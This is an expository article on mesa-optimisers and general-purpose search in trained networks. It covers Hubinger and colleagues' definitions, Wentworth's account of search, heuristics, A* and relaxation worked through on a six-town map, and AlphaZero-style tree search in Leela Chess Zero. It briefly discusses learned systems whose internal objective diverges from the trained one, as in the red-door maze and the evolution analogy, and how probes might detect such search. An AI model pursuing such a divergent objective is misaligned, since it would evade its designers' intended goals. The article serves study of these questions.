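# Mesa-optimisers and general-purpose search: how a learned planner relates to its heuristics and its world-model

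## Background: learned rules, learned planners and the idea of a mesa-optimiser

A mesa-optimiser is a trained system, usually a neural network, that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. A network can also do well without searching, by using learned rules that map a kind of situation directly to a response. Or it can combine the two, with a search that is partly made up of learned rules and guided by them. The difference matters most in situations unlike the training data, where a rule repeats the response that used to work, while a search still finds effective plans for whatever objective it has.

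### One jump, two mechanisms

Thane Ruthenis's forum essay *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* uses the example of an imaginary agent that plays platform games, steering a character through levels full of enemies and traps. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more frequent when reward follows them. At first it consists only of rules, such as "if a projectile is flying at the character, jump" and "if the goal lies to the right, move right".

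Suppose the same agent now has a planner and faces the same projectile. The planner first considers standing still and predicts a hit, then considers stepping back and predicts a fall into a pit. Finally, it considers jumping and predicts that the projectile will pass underneath. It outputs the jump because that outcome best fits the agent's goal. The essay describes this as a general loop in which the planner generates a sequence of actions, runs it in an internal model, judges the result, and generates another sequence if the result is not good enough.

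The rule and the planner produce the same jump, but they behave differently when the level has spikes on the ceiling. The bare rule still makes the character jump, and the character dies, while the planner predicts the collision and tries something else. Avoiding the spikes doesn't prove that a network is planning, though, because training could have produced a longer rule ("projectile near and no spikes overhead, so jump"). The levels in the essay also contain fragile vases, and a jump command that sometimes fires a weapon as well, and each combination could have its own rule. With enough combinations, memorising a rule for each becomes infeasible, but it is hard to tell from the game alone how many that would take for a real network.

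Rules take less computation, though. Applying a rule requires reading the screen only once, while the planner has to make a prediction for every candidate before the projectile arrives.

Those predictions come from a world-model, an internal representation of the environment that lets the system work out what its actions would lead to. For the jump, the model has to cover how high the character jumps, how fast projectiles fly and what spikes do, as well as where the character, projectiles and spikes are now. Ruthenis distinguishes a generic model of platform levels, which is enough for practising skills in imagination, from a model of the agent's immediate surroundings, which the agent needs to choose a particular sequence of moves.

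A system can have a world-model and still not plan. Some rules respond to raw observation, as when a person's eyes shut against a blinding light. Others respond to what the world-model contains, as when a person feels claustrophobic because they believe they are shut in. The platform agent might likewise predict the projectile's path and jump whenever that path meets the character. It would then use a prediction about the future without comparing courses of action.

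### Base optimiser, mesa-optimiser, mesa-objective

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Producing good results is not enough. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the search for a suitable shape.

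Machine learning always involves a base optimiser, the outer process that selects the learned system. This is usually gradient descent, which changes a network's internal settings in many small steps, each in a direction that improves its score. The score is the base objective; in the platform game it would be the reward. If the learned system is itself an optimiser, it is called a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, below rather than above), and the objective its own search uses is the mesa-objective. The platform agent with a planner has a mesa-objective, which is the standard its planner uses to compare predicted outcomes, but the agent made only of rules does not.

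Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, because training keeps any internal standard that correlates with good scores. The paper gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in the training mazes happens to be red. In those mazes, a search aimed at doors and a search aimed at red things earn the same reward. The two searches behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

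The standard illustration is biological evolution, which selects organisms roughly for how well they pass on their genes. Most organisms carry out behaviours that selection fixed in advance. Scott Alexander's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) gives the example of an insect that tries to mate with anything that has a red dot on it, including the Japanese flag. In humans, evolution instilled drives such as hunger, but the brain works out how to satisfy them, for example by opening a fridge to get some cheese. Evolution is the base optimiser here and the brain is the mesa-optimiser. The brain's objectives differ from evolution's, as a decision not to have children may show.

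Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny. One difference affects whether we should expect machine learning to produce search. Evolution shapes a brain only indirectly, through DNA, which favours compact general procedures, whereas gradient descent sets each of a network's parameters directly. Ivan Vendrov also draws this contrast in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022).

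The term "mesa-optimiser" applies to the whole network. Hubinger and colleagues use it for a network whose computation is a search, and they warn against picturing a small agent inside a bigger one. The term fits mixed designs somewhat less well, since a network may contain a planner along with many rules that bypass it. It helps to keep "planner" for the part that searches.

The term also refers to search that a system has learned. TreeQN, a game-playing network, is an optimiser because its designers built a tree search over internal states into its architecture. The 2019 paper considers whether training could produce a similar algorithm in a network that has the capacity for it but no built-in search. Alexander calls the Go program AlphaGo "kind of" a mesa-optimiser, since its makers wrote parts of it by hand and trained the rest.

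### Two meanings of "heuristic"

Much of the argument about learned search depends on the difference between two kinds of heuristic. A behavioural heuristic is a learned rule that maps a kind of situation directly to an action, like the rule that makes the character jump when a projectile approaches. A search heuristic guides where a search looks next or estimates how promising a half-finished plan is. For example, "when a projectile approaches, consider jumping first" makes the planner evaluate jumping before other actions, but the planner can still reject jumping after predicting where it leads. Experience that jumping usually gets a character past projectiles can be used in either kind of heuristic.

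The 2019 paper uses "heuristic" in two senses within a few paragraphs. Hubinger and colleagues first contrast a mesa-optimiser with a network of highly tuned heuristics, where the word means a substitute for search. They then describe the best chess and Go programs of the time as tree search with learned heuristics, where it means a component of search. Finding that a network is full of heuristics would be evidence against search in the first sense, but might be evidence for it in the second. The planning loop in Ruthenis's essay uses heuristics in the second sense, since a learned heuristic generates each candidate plan before the world-model tests it.

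The ambiguity of "search" surfaced when Vendrov argued that gradient descent is more likely to produce something like a diffuse bundle of heuristics than a search. A reader answered that a network would probably learn many heuristics about what usually works and use them to search more efficiently. Vendrov granted that search is a matter of degree. A program is more search-like the more it lists possible actions and evaluates their consequences, and less so the more directly it maps inputs to actions. But he would not call a process very search-like if it takes a handful of steps from an excellent starting point, because whatever supplied the starting point accounts for most of the result. So the two sides could agree on every detail of how a network operates and still disagree about whether to call it a search. *Searching for Search*, a forum post on how to look for such processes in networks,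 says it is unclear what the word covers.

### The picture in four claims

The forum essays share an account of how these parts fit together. It consists of four claims, which differ in epistemic status.

1. Training first produces behavioural heuristics. Ruthenis assumes this as the starting point. Hubinger and colleagues thought that many networks of 2019 would end there as well, because their makers spent far more computation on training them than on running them. That heuristics always come first is an assumption.

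2. A planner may then form, partly out of material that the heuristics supply. This is conjecture. Ruthenis tells it as a step-by-step story and heads the essay "Highly speculative, much of this is probably wrong." Whether training favours a planner at all is also in dispute: the 2019 paper expects varied tasks to favour one, and Vendrov expects limits on computation to work against it.

3. The planner finds plans with the help of search heuristics and a world-model. As a description of systems that engineers have built, this is fact, and the chess and Go programs are examples. The conjecture is that a network would arrive at the same arrangement when nobody had designed it in.

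4. Planner and behavioural heuristics go on to share control of what the system does. *Value Formation*, a later essay by Ruthenis, describes heuristics that set the problem the planner works on, that bias which plans it considers, or that override the action it recommends. The illustrations come from human experience, such as a mind that flinches away from any plan involving something frightening. For artificial networks the claim is an extrapolation.

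Experiments can test the third claim most directly, because it is about how a finished network works. The first two are about the order of events during training, so testing them requires examining a network at many stages.

### Looking inside a network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the numbers the layers produce for one input, so in the platform game they change with every frame. A single run from input to output is called a forward pass, and its length is limited. Vendrov sketches a typical case with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any planning within one pass has to fit within those limits.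 Some networks can spread the computation over several passes. Recurrent networks carry activations over from one time step to the next, and a language model runs a new pass for each word or word fragment it produces, with its earlier output as part of the input.

Probing tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. An experimenter records the activations in many situations and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict some fact from them, such as whether the character will be in the air ten frames later. If the probe does well on situations it was not trained on, the activations carry that information, though later parts of the network may not use it. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself, so experimenters tend to keep probes simple and try the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

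In a causal intervention, the experimenter changes a network's activations partway through a forward pass and observes the effect on the output. Suppose certain activations seem to encode the projectile's predicted path. The experimenter overwrites them with activations recorded in a frame where the projectile flies wide. If the agent no longer jumps, those activations contribute to the decision. However, a crude edit can push the network into a state that no real input would produce, and a changed output is then only weak evidence that the activations matter. The result is more convincing if the edit changes the behaviour exactly as the hypothesis predicts and affects nothing else.

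An agent could pass both the probe and the intervention tests without a planner, because the rule that fires whenever the predicted path meets the character would pass them. Evidence for a planner would have to show that the network represents the outcomes of several candidate actions, and that altering one of those represented outcomes, or the standard for comparing them, changes the agent's choice accordingly. Hubinger and colleagues expected in 2019 that it would be hard to establish whether a given network is a mesa-optimiser, partly because networks are difficult to interpret and partly because "optimiser" had no general and precise definition.

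## What general-purpose search takes in, does and returns

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defines search by its inputs and outputs, whereas Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by what happens inside it. A general-purpose search process takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. A simple example is a route finder, which accepts any two points on its map and returns a route between them. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan.

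Wentworth wrote the essay after finding that people who discussed search with him meant very different processes. Many pictured "babble and prune", which means generating complete candidate solutions, discarding the unpromising ones and repeating. They concluded that training would not produce search because this process is usually inefficient. Wentworth agrees that it is inefficient, but he thinks it is only one way to search and that people mostly plan in another way.

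### Planning around constraints

His example is a trip to the grocery store. The shopper knows of a dozen stores in different places, so one will probably be close by at any time, and the choice of store can wait. The shopper's calendar is nearly full, so the shopper has to choose the time first. After finding the open slots, the shopper thinks about which stores are near whatever comes before or after. The shopper then notices another constraint. Frozen food has to go into the freezer soon, so the trip should come right before going home, probably late in the day. The exact route and the space in the car's trunk can wait until the rest is settled.

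Suppose the week has 50 possible time slots, and there are 12 stores with 10 routes to each, giving 6,000 complete plans. The shopper checks the 50 slots against the calendar, finds three open, compares them and picks the one that ends with the drive home, then compares the 12 stores and the 10 routes to the chosen store. This takes 75 checks instead of 6,000. Starting with the constraint that rules out the most options helps, because a shopper who began with a favourite store might find that no open slot leaves enough time to get there, and would have to start again.

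In a comment on Wentworth's post, Leon Lang asked whether babble had really disappeared from this account, since a computer that lists the open stores still has to go through a database, and chess players sometimes run through possible moves. Wentworth replied that babble works badly when many things have to be decided at once but is fine for a small subproblem. He thinks most of the work is reducing a big problem to small ones. So comparing 12 stores one by one is babble and prune, but it is harmless because little is left to decide.

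### Subproblems and retargetability

The same saving appears in multi-step problems. If a plan needs six steps and each step offers ten actions, there are 10⁶, or 1,000,000, possible sequences. If the planner knows a situation that a good plan passes through after three steps, it can search separately for three steps from the start to this midpoint and three more from there to the goal. Each half has 10³, or 1,000, possible sequences, so the total falls to 2,000.

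Usually the planner isn't given the midpoint and has to guess. Trying 20 possible midpoints means searching 20 × 2,000, or 40,000 sequences, a twenty-fifth of the full search. Trying 500 means searching as many sequences as the full search. The method also depends on good guesses, because if none of the 20 midpoints lies on a workable plan, the search fails after 40,000 trials.

Each half is a planning problem too, and the planner can split it again. A twelve-step problem has a trillion sequences. Trying 20 midpoints turns it into 40 six-step problems. If the planner splits each of these in the same way, it has 40,000 sequences to check per six-step problem, or 1.6 million in total. This involves working on 1,600 three-step problems. Only 400 of them end at the original goal. The other 1,200 end at a midpoint, so a search procedure that could aim only at the original goal would be useless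 for them.

This is why recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller versions of its problem, needs a *retargetable* search, meaning one that can be given a different goal without changing anything else. In Wentworth's example, a route finder looking for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle first uses the same method to look for a way from Los Angeles to Sacramento. *Searching for Search* adds that even a system trained on only one target has a reason to be retargetable, if it solves its problem through subproblems with their own targets. Wentworth uses this point as part of his argument that training will produce general-purpose search.

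Good waypoints reduce the search more as the plan gets longer. With a waypoint every three steps, the planner searches 2,000 sequences for a six-step plan, 4,000 for a twelve-step plan and 10,000 for a thirty-step plan. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves a general result of this kind: under stated assumptions, solving a problem at several levels of detail reduces the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

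The arithmetic above assumes that the subproblems don't interfere with each other, which isn't true of every problem. The solved state of a 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube can naturally be split into subgoals, but Korf (1985) observed that every known algorithm for the puzzle has to undo subgoals it has already achieved. A planner that refused to do this would get stuck. John Pollock's *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* describes the same problem for goals with several parts, where plans made separately for each part may interfere destructively when the planner combines them. For example, two errands might both need the car at five o'clock. A planner that works through subproblems therefore has to check that the partial plans fit together, and sometimes has to revise them.

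### Selection and control

A system can also reach a goal without having a plan for it. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski wrote that people should distinguish two clusters of things that the word "optimiser" covers. A selection process tries options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and then outputs one. The rejected options have no consequences beyond the effort of evaluating them. A control process gets only one attempt. Demski's model case is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and adjusts its course as it flies. The missile can't fly several paths and keep the best, and every adjustment affects which paths remain open.

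The 2019 definition of an optimiser covers selection but not control. Demski doubts that this was obviously the right choice, because a controller might pursue something harmful very effectively without any internal search. He offers no formal definition of the distinction, finds counterexamples to the ones he considers, and raises the possibility that selection and control are two ways to analyse a system rather than two kinds of system.

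Selection and control often occur together in practice. A chess program is a controller in the game, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by evaluating many possibilities. An efficient search is also partly a controller, because each evaluation uses up computing time and the search has to choose well what to evaluate next. The better it chooses, the fewer candidates it evaluates and the less it resembles selection. This helps explain why Vendrov and his reader, in the exchange described in the background section, could disagree about whether a few steps from an excellent starting point count as search.

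Richard Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, applied the distinction to human careers. A chief executive can mostly keep a company on course by correcting deviations. A high-school student who wants to become one is too far from the goal to steer towards it, and first has to select among plans. A commenter objected that the student still faces a control problem, because they get only one career. The commenter's criterion was how large a gap the world-model has to bridge between the evaluation and the real outcome. A dancer who learns six dances and lets a coach choose the best is closer to selection, because the only gap is between the coach's taste and the judges'. On this reading, a planner that tests plans in a world-model falls between selection and control, because it compares many predictions but acts only once.

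Four familiar systems show how Demski's distinction and Wentworth's definition come apart.

| System | Selection or control? | General-purpose search? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Control | No. It returns no plan, and the only goal it accepts is a temperature |
| Chess engine | Control in the game, selection in choosing a move | In part. It accepts any position, but always with the goal of winning |
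| Route planner | Selection, largely among partial routes | Yes, within its map |
| Lookup table of routes | Neither, once someone has filled it in | Unclear. It returns a plan for every pair of places it lists |

A thermostat shows why retargetability alone is not enough to identify general-purpose search. Turning the dial gives it a new goal, which it pursues competently, but it does not plan and can take only a narrow range of goals.

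The chess engine is closer to general-purpose search than it may appear from the table. *Searching for Search* points out that the target in this kind of search is an evaluation function, a formula that scores positions. A programmer could substitute a function that gives high scores for losing pieces, and the same search would look for ways to lose them.

The lookup table is the hardest case. A table covering 1,000 towns needs 999,000 entries, one for each ordered pair, and it answers any request on its list as well as a route planner would. If a road closes, a route planner with a corrected map finds a detour, but the table keeps giving routes that use the closed road until someone computes new entries. Wentworth's condition that the range of problems be "fairly broad" may exclude small tables, but it sets no threshold, and a sufficiently large table would satisfy it.

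### Is the definition too broad to find anything?

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut said he probably agreed with Wentworth about what processes exist, but found the definition too general to be useful. The definition seems to include the standard matrix calculation for fitting a line to data, which works on any data set of the right form and computes the best fit directly, without comparing alternatives. Sourbut would call this calculation a powerful heuristic. He reserves "search" for processes that weigh proposals, though he accepts that a skilled reasoner may need to consider only one proposal before going ahead.

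This breadth makes it harder to find a search inside a neural network. An experimenter might look for activations that represent candidate solutions, such as possible chess moves. But *Searching for Search* points out that a network could be searching over constraints, such as threats that any good plan has to deal with, and might never represent complete plans. Its candidates could also be in a compressed form that nobody recognises. Chess masters remember a common arrangement of pawns as a single unit, and a network may have units of its own that match no human concept. In a hand-written route finder, the goal is a location on a map, but nobody knows what form it would take in a search that a network had learned.

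A looser criterion includes too much. If search means narrowing many possibilities down to a few, an image classifier qualifies, because it reduces a vast range of possible images to a single label. *Searching for Search* gives this example and notes that a classifier doesn't seem to do the kind of optimisation people worry about.

In *Searching for Searching for Search*, Rubi Hudson (2024) tries to define search broadly enough to cover every reasonable case. He compares three methods. Babble and prune generates options at random and uses the best ones to focus the next round, gradient descent repeatedly modifies a single option, and binary search starts with all the options and removes half at each step. To fit all three, his definition describes a process that starts with sets of possible actions, outcomes or intermediate points, repeatedly turns them into new sets, and ends by choosing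 one action. He considers this definition broad enough but "useless" as guidance on what to look for in a network. He notes that even a thermostat could count as searching over the two options "up" and "down".

Hudson suggests looking for smaller operations instead, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options. These have tighter definitions, but they overlap too, since merging two options has the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other. He adds that many algorithms that qualify as search don't imply any overall goal. People look for search in large part to learn what a system is trying to achieve, and finding one of these algorithms wouldn't show that.

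Wentworth can answer part of this objection, because he defines search by what it accomplishes, not by its mechanism. On his account, one checks whether a process does its job by working out what its plan would lead to and comparing that with the goal. The process itself may do little of this evaluation. The answer is sound, but accepting it means conceding the objection's main point, because an experimenter can't use a definition by function to decide which activations to examine.

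One can test for general-purpose search from a system's behaviour by keeping the environment the same, changing the goal, and checking whether the system plans competently for the new goal. Suppose the platform-game agent from the background section has always headed for the exit on the right, and an experimenter now sets it the goal of reaching a particular vase on the left. If the agent reaches the vase at the first attempt, and does as well with many other goals that it never had in training, it is implausible that it has a separate rule for each. If it heads for the exit anyway, it may have no retargetable search, or the experimenter may have failed to change the goal that the search uses. Changing the goal is easy in systems that accept goals as part of their input, but in others the goal may be somewhere inside the network.

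How new goals interact matters more than how many there are. A level with 100 objects allows 970,200 instructions to collect three of them in a given order, and no agent could practise more than a fraction of these. But an agent with 100 separate rules, one for reaching each object, could follow every instruction by running three rules in a row. The test is more informative when the steps interfere with each other, for instance when picking up one object blocks the way to another. Running separate rules in sequence would then fail for some orders, and the agent would have to consider the whole task.

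Passing the test of changed goals would still be evidence only about an agent's function. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both behavioural and mechanistic definitions of goal-directedness, and argues that calling a system goal-directed says only how well a formal model of an agent fits it. The 2019 definition also requires a mesa-optimiser to search internally and represent its objective explicitly, and an agent could pass the test without showing that it does either.

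### What search leaves out

Wentworth opens with the example of Benito, whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, building a prototype of an office and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. People can take on nearly arbitrary tasks and work out how to do them. Wentworth calls this general-purpose problem-solving, and search is only one part of it. To house 13 people, someone has to find out which rooms are free and understand something about how landlords respond to late requests. Search turns that knowledge and the goal into a plan. Someone then has to make the calls, pay the deposits, and notice when a booking falls through and the plan needs to change.

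Wentworth asks only that general-purpose search solve a broad range of problems, ideally in some realistic environment. It doesn't have to solve every problem, since that would include problems with no known efficient method.

The difference between searching and problem-solving affects how to interpret a failed test. If the platform agent sets off for the vase and falls into a pit, its search may have failed, or it may have found a good plan for the level as the agent modelled it, without the pit. Demski notes that a search inside a controller can do only as well as its model allows, even though the agent's success depends on what really happens. To tell the two failures apart, an experimenter has to find out what the agent believed about the level, then check whether its plan would have worked if those beliefs had been true.

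## How heuristics guide a search and how search produces new heuristics

Splitting a problem into subproblems leaves fewer plans to examine, but the planner still has to decide which to examine first. Search heuristics guide that decision. A* (pronounced "A-star") is the classic example of an algorithm that uses one. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published it in 1968 as part of the project that built Shakey, a mobile robot meant to plan its own actions. A* finds the shortest route through a network of points, and it is easy to follow by hand on a small map.

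### A* on a map of six towns

Suppose six towns lie along a straight line in the order D, C, A, S, B, G. Winding roads connect them: S–A is 2 km long, S–B 2 km, A–C 2 km, C–D 2 km and B–G 3 km. A driver in S wants the shortest route to G.

A* keeps a waiting list of towns that it has reached but not yet dealt with. For each town n on the list it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from S to n, and h(n) is the heuristic, an estimate of the distance still to go. On this map h is the straight-line distance to G, which is 4 km from S, 5 from A, 3 from B, 6 from C and 7 from D. At each step A* expands the town with the lowest f, which means taking it off the list and, unless it is the goal, adding the towns its roads lead to.

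| Step | Town expanded | Waiting list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | B: 2 + 3 = 5; A: 2 + 5 = 7 |
| 2 | B | G: 5 + 0 = 5; A: 7 |
| 3 | G | Search ends with the route S–B–G, 5 km |

A* expands three towns. Without h, the search always expands the next nearest town to S by road, so it expands five (S, A, B, C and G). It expands A and C because they are close to S, although they lie in the wrong direction. On a large map, this search spreads in every direction until it has covered every town closer to S than the goal is.

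A* is certain to return the shortest route only if h never overestimates the remaining distance. Suppose a new 6 km road runs directly from S to G. After expanding S, the waiting list contains G with f = 6 + 0 = 6 and B with f = 2 + 3 = 5, so A* tries B first and still finds the 5 km route. If h had estimated the distance from B to G as 5 km instead of 3, B's f would be 7, and A* would take G off the list first and return the 6 km road.

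With an h that never overestimates, this can't happen. When G comes off the list, its f is the actual length of a complete route, because h(G) is 0. Each unfinished route has an f at least as high, and that f is never more than the route's length when finished, so none of them can turn out shorter. Programmers sometimes give up this guarantee to save time. If they multiply such an h by 1.5, A* usually finishes sooner, and its route is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

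### Getting a heuristic by ignoring constraints

The straight-line distances on this map are useful only for trips to G. Wentworth asks how a search could be both efficient and general if every new goal needs a new heuristic, and gives two answers. One is that heuristics can be produced by general methods, of which problem relaxation is the best understood. The planner drops some constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution to guide the search on the full problem.

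On the map, the dropped constraint is that cars have to stay on roads. The easier problem is then to travel from any town to G across open country, and its solution is a straight line of length h. Wentworth gives the example of a maze, where ignoring the walls produces the same heuristic. Relaxation also explains why the straight-line distance never overestimates the distance by road. Every road route is still allowed in the easier problem, so the shortest route there can't be longer than the shortest route by road.

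Now suppose the driver wants to go to D. The old values of h mislead the search, because they make B (f = 5) look better than A (f = 7). A* goes to B and G before turning back, and it expands all six towns, as many as a search with no heuristic. The old values also overestimate the distance from C, putting it 6 km from the goal when D is only 2 km away by road. With such overestimates, on a map with several routes to D, A* might return one that isn't the shortest.

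Ignoring the roads again gives new values for h, the straight-line distances to D: 3 km from S, 2 from A, 4 from B, 1 from C and 7 from G. A* expands S, then A (2 + 2 = 4), then C (4 + 1 = 5). D now has an f of 6 + 0 = 6, which ties with B's 2 + 4 = 6. If the program breaks ties in favour of the lower h, it expands D next and finishes after expanding four towns. If it expands B first, it finishes after five.

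Each table of distances is specific to one goal, but the same method can produce a table for any town on the map. Leon Lang's comment on Wentworth's post distinguishes a heuristic, which takes in a problem and returns a solution or an easier problem, from a heuristic generator, which takes in a problem and returns a heuristic. A general search can therefore have specialised guidance by generating it after it is given the goal.

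A planner that relaxes a problem still has to choose which constraints to drop. If it ignores distance as well as roads, the heuristic h is 0 everywhere and gives no guidance. If it ignores nothing, h is exact, but calculating it means solving the original problem. A good relaxation is much easier to solve than the original problem but still resembles it. Lang doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because the planner already needs some idea of how the problem divides into parts.

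Solving the easier problem can also produce part of a plan instead of a number. In the grocery trip of the previous section, the shopper looks for an open time slot while ignoring the stores, the route and the frozen food, and the rest of the search builds on that slot. But the slot doesn't have the guarantee that A* gets from a distance estimate that is never too high, and the shopper may have to go back and choose another.

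Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter, suggested testing how general an agent is by checking whether it can generate heuristics. He expected an agent that can generate new ones to do far better on unfamiliar tasks than one that keeps reusing a few. On the map, an agent that has memorised the distances to G reaches G as quickly as an agent that can measure distances to any town, and the two differ only when someone changes the destination.

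### Do heuristics depend on the goal?

Wentworth's other answer is that many heuristics don't have to change with the goal, because they depend mostly on the environment. For example, choosing the time slot first is a good way for a busy person to plan a meeting, a workout or a trip to the movies, but a poor way for someone with an empty calendar.

He gives two reasons to expect this. The first is that the problems in an environment share many constraints, such as the laws of physics, human laws, and limits on time and money. Different goals tend to be limited by the same few constraints, so relaxing the others produces similar heuristics for all these goals. The second is that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a small number of summary quantities, while noise wipes out the details. A planner pursuing almost any distant goal should then pay attention to the same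 summaries. The first reason follows from how relaxation works, if the same constraints do keep limiting different goals. The second is a conjecture about how the world is structured.

In the map example, the claim holds for the rule "prefer towns closer to the goal in a straight line", which worked for both G and D, but not for the values of h, which all changed when the destination moved from G to D. The rule depends on the environment because it needs roads that roughly follow straight lines. In a mountain valley with a single pass, the best route may first lead away from the goal, in which case a search using the rule explores many dead ends first.

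Moving the destination is a small change, though, because the goal is still to reach a place. A bigger change shows where the claim fails. Earlier versions of the chess program Stockfish scored positions with a hand-written formula. An excerpt on a University of Vermont page adds up terms for the value of the pieces, the squares they stand on, the pawns and the pieces' mobility, most of them calculated as one side's total minus the other's. The full formula also had a term for king safety. The formula is a good guide to winning at chess.

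Suppose the goal is now to walk one's king to the far edge of the board, whatever happens to the other pieces. The board and rules are the same, but the formula now misleads the search because it gives better scores to positions where the king stays sheltered at home. It also adds a lot to the score for an extra queen, even if the queen does nothing to clear the king's path. The program can keep its rules for generating legal moves and its general method of searching through them, but it loses most of what made it strong.

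Relaxation can still supply a heuristic. If the program ignores all the other pieces, a king on its home row needs seven moves to reach the far edge. This estimate is never too high and is easy to calculate for any position. But it guides the search toward this goal much less well than the old formula guided it toward winning, because it ignores everything the opponent could do. So a program can stay general by making new heuristics, but they may be much less useful than the ones tuned to the old goal.

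Lang, summarising Wentworth, writes that heuristics seem not to depend on the goal "at least for similar types of goals", such as reaching one city or another. How far this applies to a trained network depends on how varied its training goals were. If a network is trained only to win at chess, nothing in its training pushes it to keep its rules about chess separate from its rules about winning.

### Stored answers

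A planner can also save work by storing solutions to problems that come up often. Wentworth doesn't count these cached solutions as heuristics, because they mostly speed up a search without steering it. If a route planner has stored the best route from B to G, it can add that route as soon as a search reaches B, but the stored route doesn't help it decide whether to go through B. He expects caching to help with many goals, because different goals often share subproblems. Most trips out of a town, for example, start with the same drive to the main road.

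In the comments, Lucius Bushnaq objected that a stored solution is a heuristic too. He argued that both methods replace a hard problem with a closely related easy one. Relaxation makes the related problem easy by removing constraints, while with a stored solution it is easy because the answer is already known. Antoine de Scorraille replied that the two still do different jobs in a program, since relaxation reduces the space to search and a stored solution avoids repeating a calculation.

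The map supports both views, depending on how the planner uses the stored answer. The road distance from C to G is 9 km, but h gives 6. A planner that has stored the 9 could use it in place of h. This would steer the search by raising C's f from 4 + 6 = 10 to 4 + 9 = 13, so that C would be expanded later.

Like the lookup table in the previous section, a stored answer can go out of date when the roads change. If roadworks lengthen the road from B to G from 3 km to 5, a planner that uses the stored distance will give the length of the trip from S as 5 km instead of 7. The error reaches the final answer because the stored distance replaces part of the search. An inaccurate estimate that only guides the search doesn't have to make the answer wrong. The straight-line distance from B to G is still 3 km, a valid underestimate, and A* finds the correct trip length once it checks the road.

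### How AlphaZero turns search into heuristics

Relaxation requires someone, or some part of the planner, to select which constraints to drop. AlphaZero, the successor to the Go program AlphaGo, instead learns its heuristics from the results of its own searches, and it is the clearest working example of search and heuristics improving each other. Its engineers built in the search procedure itself.

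The design uses a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value network, which predicts the result of the game from a given position. In practice they are usually two outputs of one network. The chess program Leela Chess Zero follows the same design, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how its training works:

1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, which repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't scored yet.
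2. The value network scores that position, and the search adds the score to its running average for each move along the line.
3. When the search ends, the program plays the move that it has visited most often.
4. After the game, training adjusts the policy network to predict what share of the visits each move received. It adjusts the value network to predict who won.
5. The adjusted networks guide the searches in the next games.

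To decide which move to follow from a position s, programs of this kind use a formula that balances what the search has found so far against what the policy network proposed. In its standard form, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average score the search has found after move a, P(s,a) is the probability the policy network assigns to move a, N(s,a) is the number of visits to move a, and N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s. The constant c determines how much weight the policy network gets. A move with a high probability gets a large bonus at first, and the bonus shrinks as the search visits that move more often.

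For example, take a position with two moves, and let c be 1. The policy network gives a quiet move a probability of 0.8 and a sacrifice 0.2. Suppose that each visit to the quiet move returns a score of 0.1 and each visit to the sacrifice returns 0.5, on a scale where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. A move without visits has a Q of 0, and the quiet move goes first. After five visits to it, its total is 0.1 + 0.8 × √5 / 6, or about 0.40. The sacrifice has reached 0.2 × √5, or about 0.45, so the sixth visit goes to the sacrifice. Because the sacrifice scores higher, it then gets most of the later visits. After 100 visits, the sacrifice has received 82 and the quiet move 18.

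The program plays the sacrifice, although the policy network gave the quiet move a higher probability. The visit shares, 0.82 and 0.18, then become the policy network's training target for this position. If the network learned this target exactly, the next search from the same position would give its first 16 visits to the sacrifice. The search has produced a new heuristic, and the next search can use the time saved to look further ahead.

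The search can improve on the policy network because it compares scores for positions further ahead. It can improve on the value network's score for the current position because it averages many scores of later positions, where the consequences of a move are easier to see. Neither improvement is guaranteed. If the value network misjudges all the positions that follow a sacrifice, more visits will only repeat the mistake, and only the results of actual games can correct it.

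Sandmann and colleagues measured how much search adds in Leela, using 8,648 chess puzzles that its policy network gets wrong and in which the network's later layers override a correct move found earlier. In 97.0% of them, the value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the policy chose, so comparing the two moves one step ahead would have corrected nearly all of these errors. When the researchers ran the full search from the training procedure, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The puzzles all have one clearly best line and were ones the policy network had failed, so these figures don't show how often search changes a move in an ordinary game.

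### One policy network, two kinds of heuristic

If Leela may evaluate only the current position, it plays the move to which its policy network gives the highest probability. The network is then a behavioural heuristic, since it maps a position directly to a move. It is strong even when used this way. It solved 88.6% of 10,000 puzzles by always choosing its top move, and it reached a rating of 2237 in rapid games on the chess site Lichess, with some randomness in its first five moves. If Leela may evaluate many positions, the same network, with the same weights, is a search heuristic. The search looks first at the moves the network rates most probable, but it can reject them.

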